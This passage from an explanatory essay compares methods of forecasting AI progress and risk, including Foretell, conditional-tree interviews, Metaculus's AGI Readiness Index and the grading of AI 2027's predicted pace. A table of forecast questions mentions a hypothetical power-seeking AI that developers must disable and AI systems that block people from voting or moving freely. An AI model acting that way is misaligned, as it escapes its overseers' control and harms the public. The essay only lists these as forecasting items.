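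The groups' forecasts differed significantly on three statistics. The optimists expected large technology companies to have higher revenue and more valuable defense contracts, while the others expected more Americans to have low confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three. CSET compares the crowd to a reliable third party that can arbitrate a large disagreement when it comes from smaller ones about things that can be forecast.

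However, a forecast can settle an argument only between people who agree on what it implies, and the two groups disagreed about what one of the signs meant. Nearly half the optimists believed that a stronger US technology sector would improve the relationship, and nobody in the other group did. If one of these optimists accepts the crowd's lower revenue forecast, she has a reason to become less optimistic, but a high forecast would have given the other group no reason to change its mind.

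The study split only 17 participants into two groups, so a few unusual people could produce or hide a difference between the groups. CSET presented it as a proof of concept. The study is more convincing as a way to find the source of a disagreement than as evidence about who was right.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Page and colleagues chose Foretell's predictors themselves. For the conditional trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues instead interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each person first estimated the probability that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would change that estimate considerably.

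Interviewees had to think each event had at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given that an earlier event in the interview had happened. The events therefore formed branches, with each branch following what the interviewee would want to know next if an event happened. The researchers turned the answers into the 75 questions that the eight skeptical forecasters rated.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two existing platforms. The table lists the five questions from each set with the highest value of information, expressed as a percentage of the maximum.

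| From interviews | Value | From platforms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
| AI systems block many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.55% | A long-running bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
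| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

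The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms. Their users choose questions that interest them, and a question about AI can be important without revealing much about extinction. The interviewers asked specifically for events that bear on extinction, then selected the most promising. So the study shows that looking for informative questions works better than picking popular ones, which is useful but not very surprising. It doesn't show that two dozen long interviews work better than, say, an afternoon's discussion with the same aim.

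The winning question also has a practical weakness. Mass deaths followed by an ineffectual response would already be part of the catastrophe, and the question doesn't resolve until 2050. Ranking questions by information alone tends to favor events this close to the outcome, because it ignores how much time they leave for action. The question about deep learning revenue is more useful as a warning. It concerns an ordinary business figure, resolves in 2030, and scored six times as high as the best platform question.

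All these scores are based on how the eight forecasters expected to react. People can mispredict their own reactions, just as they can mispredict events. Someone who says that a rogue AI would raise her estimate tenfold may not raise it that much if one appears and she decides that developers handled it well.

### Metaculus's indexes

The interviews and conditional forecasts took a lot of work, and Metaculus wanted something quicker. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes a way to combine forecasts on several questions into one number between −100 and 100. Whoever builds an index gives each question a weight and decides whether a yes should push the index up or down. The index is the weighted average.

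The first was the AGI Readiness Index, about how prepared the world will be if AGI arrives in 2030. Participants at a November workshop at The Curve, a conference on AI, imagined that they could put three questions to an oracle about the world just before that arrival. They refined the suggestions, looked for questions that overlapped as little as possible, and distributed ten points each. Eight questions survived. Two tied for the highest weight:

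- whether legislation would require transparency, third-party audits and compliance with responsible scaling policies (developers' written commitments on safety)
- whether there would be a public list of AI safety incidents

Suppose the first of these questions had 20% of the total weight, with a certain yes counted as 100 and a certain no as −100. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of such a law from 40% to 70%, the question's value would rise from −20 to 40 and the index would rise by 12 points, whether they expected a strict law or one with almost no enforcement. The incident list is also hard to interpret, because publishing it would show that someone was paying attention, but a long list would also show that many things had gone wrong.

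An index near zero is also ambiguous. It could mean that forecasters put all eight questions at 50% and don't know how ready the world will be, or that they are certain four will turn out well and four badly, and so know which preparations will be missing.

The oracle exercise probably influenced which subjects made the list. Hickman notes that people wouldn't waste a question on something they thought they already knew. That is sensible when questioning an oracle, but it can leave out a condition that everyone takes for granted and that later fails. The exercise also assumed that AGI arrives in 2030. Lawmakers who saw AGI coming would be more likely to regulate it. An ordinary forecast of legislation by 2030 also covers futures without AGI, so it would understate how ready the world would be in the futures the index is about.

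Hickman hoped that people would disagree with the weights, and wrote that an index's weights could even be "completely 'vibes-based.'" This openness is a good reason to treat an index as a starting point for an argument. Metaculus can score the forecasts on each question when it resolves, but no event will show whether the correct value for readiness was 30 or −20.

### An expert panel that expected too little

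The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys specialists and superforecasters about AI repeatedly, so it can show how opinions change and how early expectations turn out. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

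It is less clear what this implies for the panel's AGI forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding because AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

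The experts may have underestimated how fast AI is improving in general, in which case 2050 is probably too late. Or they may have underestimated only how quickly developers can raise scores on a published test, in which case the date might still be reasonable. A varied basket can help to separate these explanations. A general underestimate is more likely if the same experts also expected too little revenue, adoption and task automation, while a mistake specific to tests is more likely if they were about right on those.

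### How fast is 65% of the predicted pace?

It is clear which way the panel erred, but not by how much. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it tried to measure the size of the error too. Across many metrics, it estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and it later put the figure at about 75%. This comparison was possible because *AI 2027* made more specific predictions than most stories about the future do. But the 65% figure depends on several choices, beginning with how to measure pace on a single metric.

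Suppose a scenario predicts that some quantity will grow eightfold in a year, and it grows fourfold. Eightfold growth is three doublings and fourfold growth is two, so the quantity grew at 67% of the predicted pace. But it reached half its predicted level, and its increase (from 1 to 4 instead of from 1 to 8) was 43% of the predicted increase. For anything that grows exponentially, counting doublings is the most sensible choice, because it also gives the delay: the quantity took 12 months to reach the level predicted for month eight. Pace is harder to measure for test scores, because they can't keep doubling as they approach 100%.

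The next choice is how to combine the metrics. Suppose five of them progressed at 160%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 30% of the predicted pace.

| Method | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| Mean | 76% |
| Geometric mean | 64% |
| Median | 60% |
| Mean without the fastest metric | 55% |
| Mean with a second metric at 160% | 90% |

The last row matters because two metrics often rise for the same reason. If the fastest metric is an AI company's revenue, for example, a grader could easily add the company's market value too. The average would then go up by 14 points even though AI had progressed no faster. A grader can reduce this problem by first averaging the metrics within each kind, such as finance, compute and capability, and then averaging the results.

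The estimated pace is even less stable when little time has passed since the forecast. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and Greenblatt judged that by October AI had reached only the scenario's June. By that judgment, two months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of 33%. If he had chosen July, the pace would have been 50%. A one-month disagreement about where AI stands can therefore move the estimate by 17 percentage points, although the effect shrinks as more time passes.

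The rise from 65% to 75% could mean that AI progress accelerated. If both figures covered the whole period since publication and the second period was twice as long as the first, progress in the second half must have run at about 85% of the predicted pace. An average can also rise because the measurements in it change. For example, METR's time horizons became unreliable above 16 hours, so a grader in mid-2026 had to drop the metric, use a lower bound or accept an uncertain estimate, and each choice would give a different average.

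These differences matter when people turn a pace into a date. An event that the scenario placed 24 months after its start would take 37 months at 65% and 32 months at 75%. These figures assume a constant pace, which may not hold. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, so a delay in automating research would postpone the acceleration that later events depend on. Someone who wants to know when the automated coder will arrive should therefore look at coding uplift separately, because an overall pace of 75% could combine strong revenue with slow progress in uplift.

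### Relevance is still a matter of judgment

Foretell's resolved questions, LEAP's benchmark forecasts and the grading of *AI 2027* show whether people predicted the items in a basket correctly. The signs Tetlock's experts chose, the workshop's weights and the value-of-information scores show which items people thought were relevant. None of these projects has tested whether its items predict the larger outcome they stand for.

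Accurate forecasts on an item don't show that the item is relevant. Foretell's crowd forecast remote work almost perfectly, yet that forecast would have pushed a simple average toward a scenario of falling tensions that didn't occur. An item can also be relevant when everyone forecasts it badly. LEAP's experts may have learned more about AI from the benchmark results that surprised them than from the ones they expected.

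Karger and colleagues suggested that question writers practice on games such as Battleship, where a computer can calculate how much the best possible question would reveal and compare that with the players' questions. This would measure skill at asking questions, but they acknowledged that the comparison isn't available in real forecasting. They also proposed a randomized trial in which some policymakers would see forecasts on highly rated questions and others would see an arbitrary collection from public websites. If the first group changed its views faster, that would show that the questions were persuasive, but not that the new views were more accurate.

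A better test would use a few hundred large questions due within two or three years. Researchers could build baskets for them, record the weights in advance, and check whether heavily weighted signs predicted the outcomes better than popular ones did. They would still have to assume that what works over three years also works over 30, but they currently have no measurements for either period.

McCaslin and colleagues hope to check part of this when their first questions come due in 2030, by seeing whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. For example, forecasters will have been consistent if deep learning revenue passes its threshold and they revise their estimates as promised. It will take much longer to learn whether revenue was a good sign of danger, because the question it was meant to inform runs to 2100.
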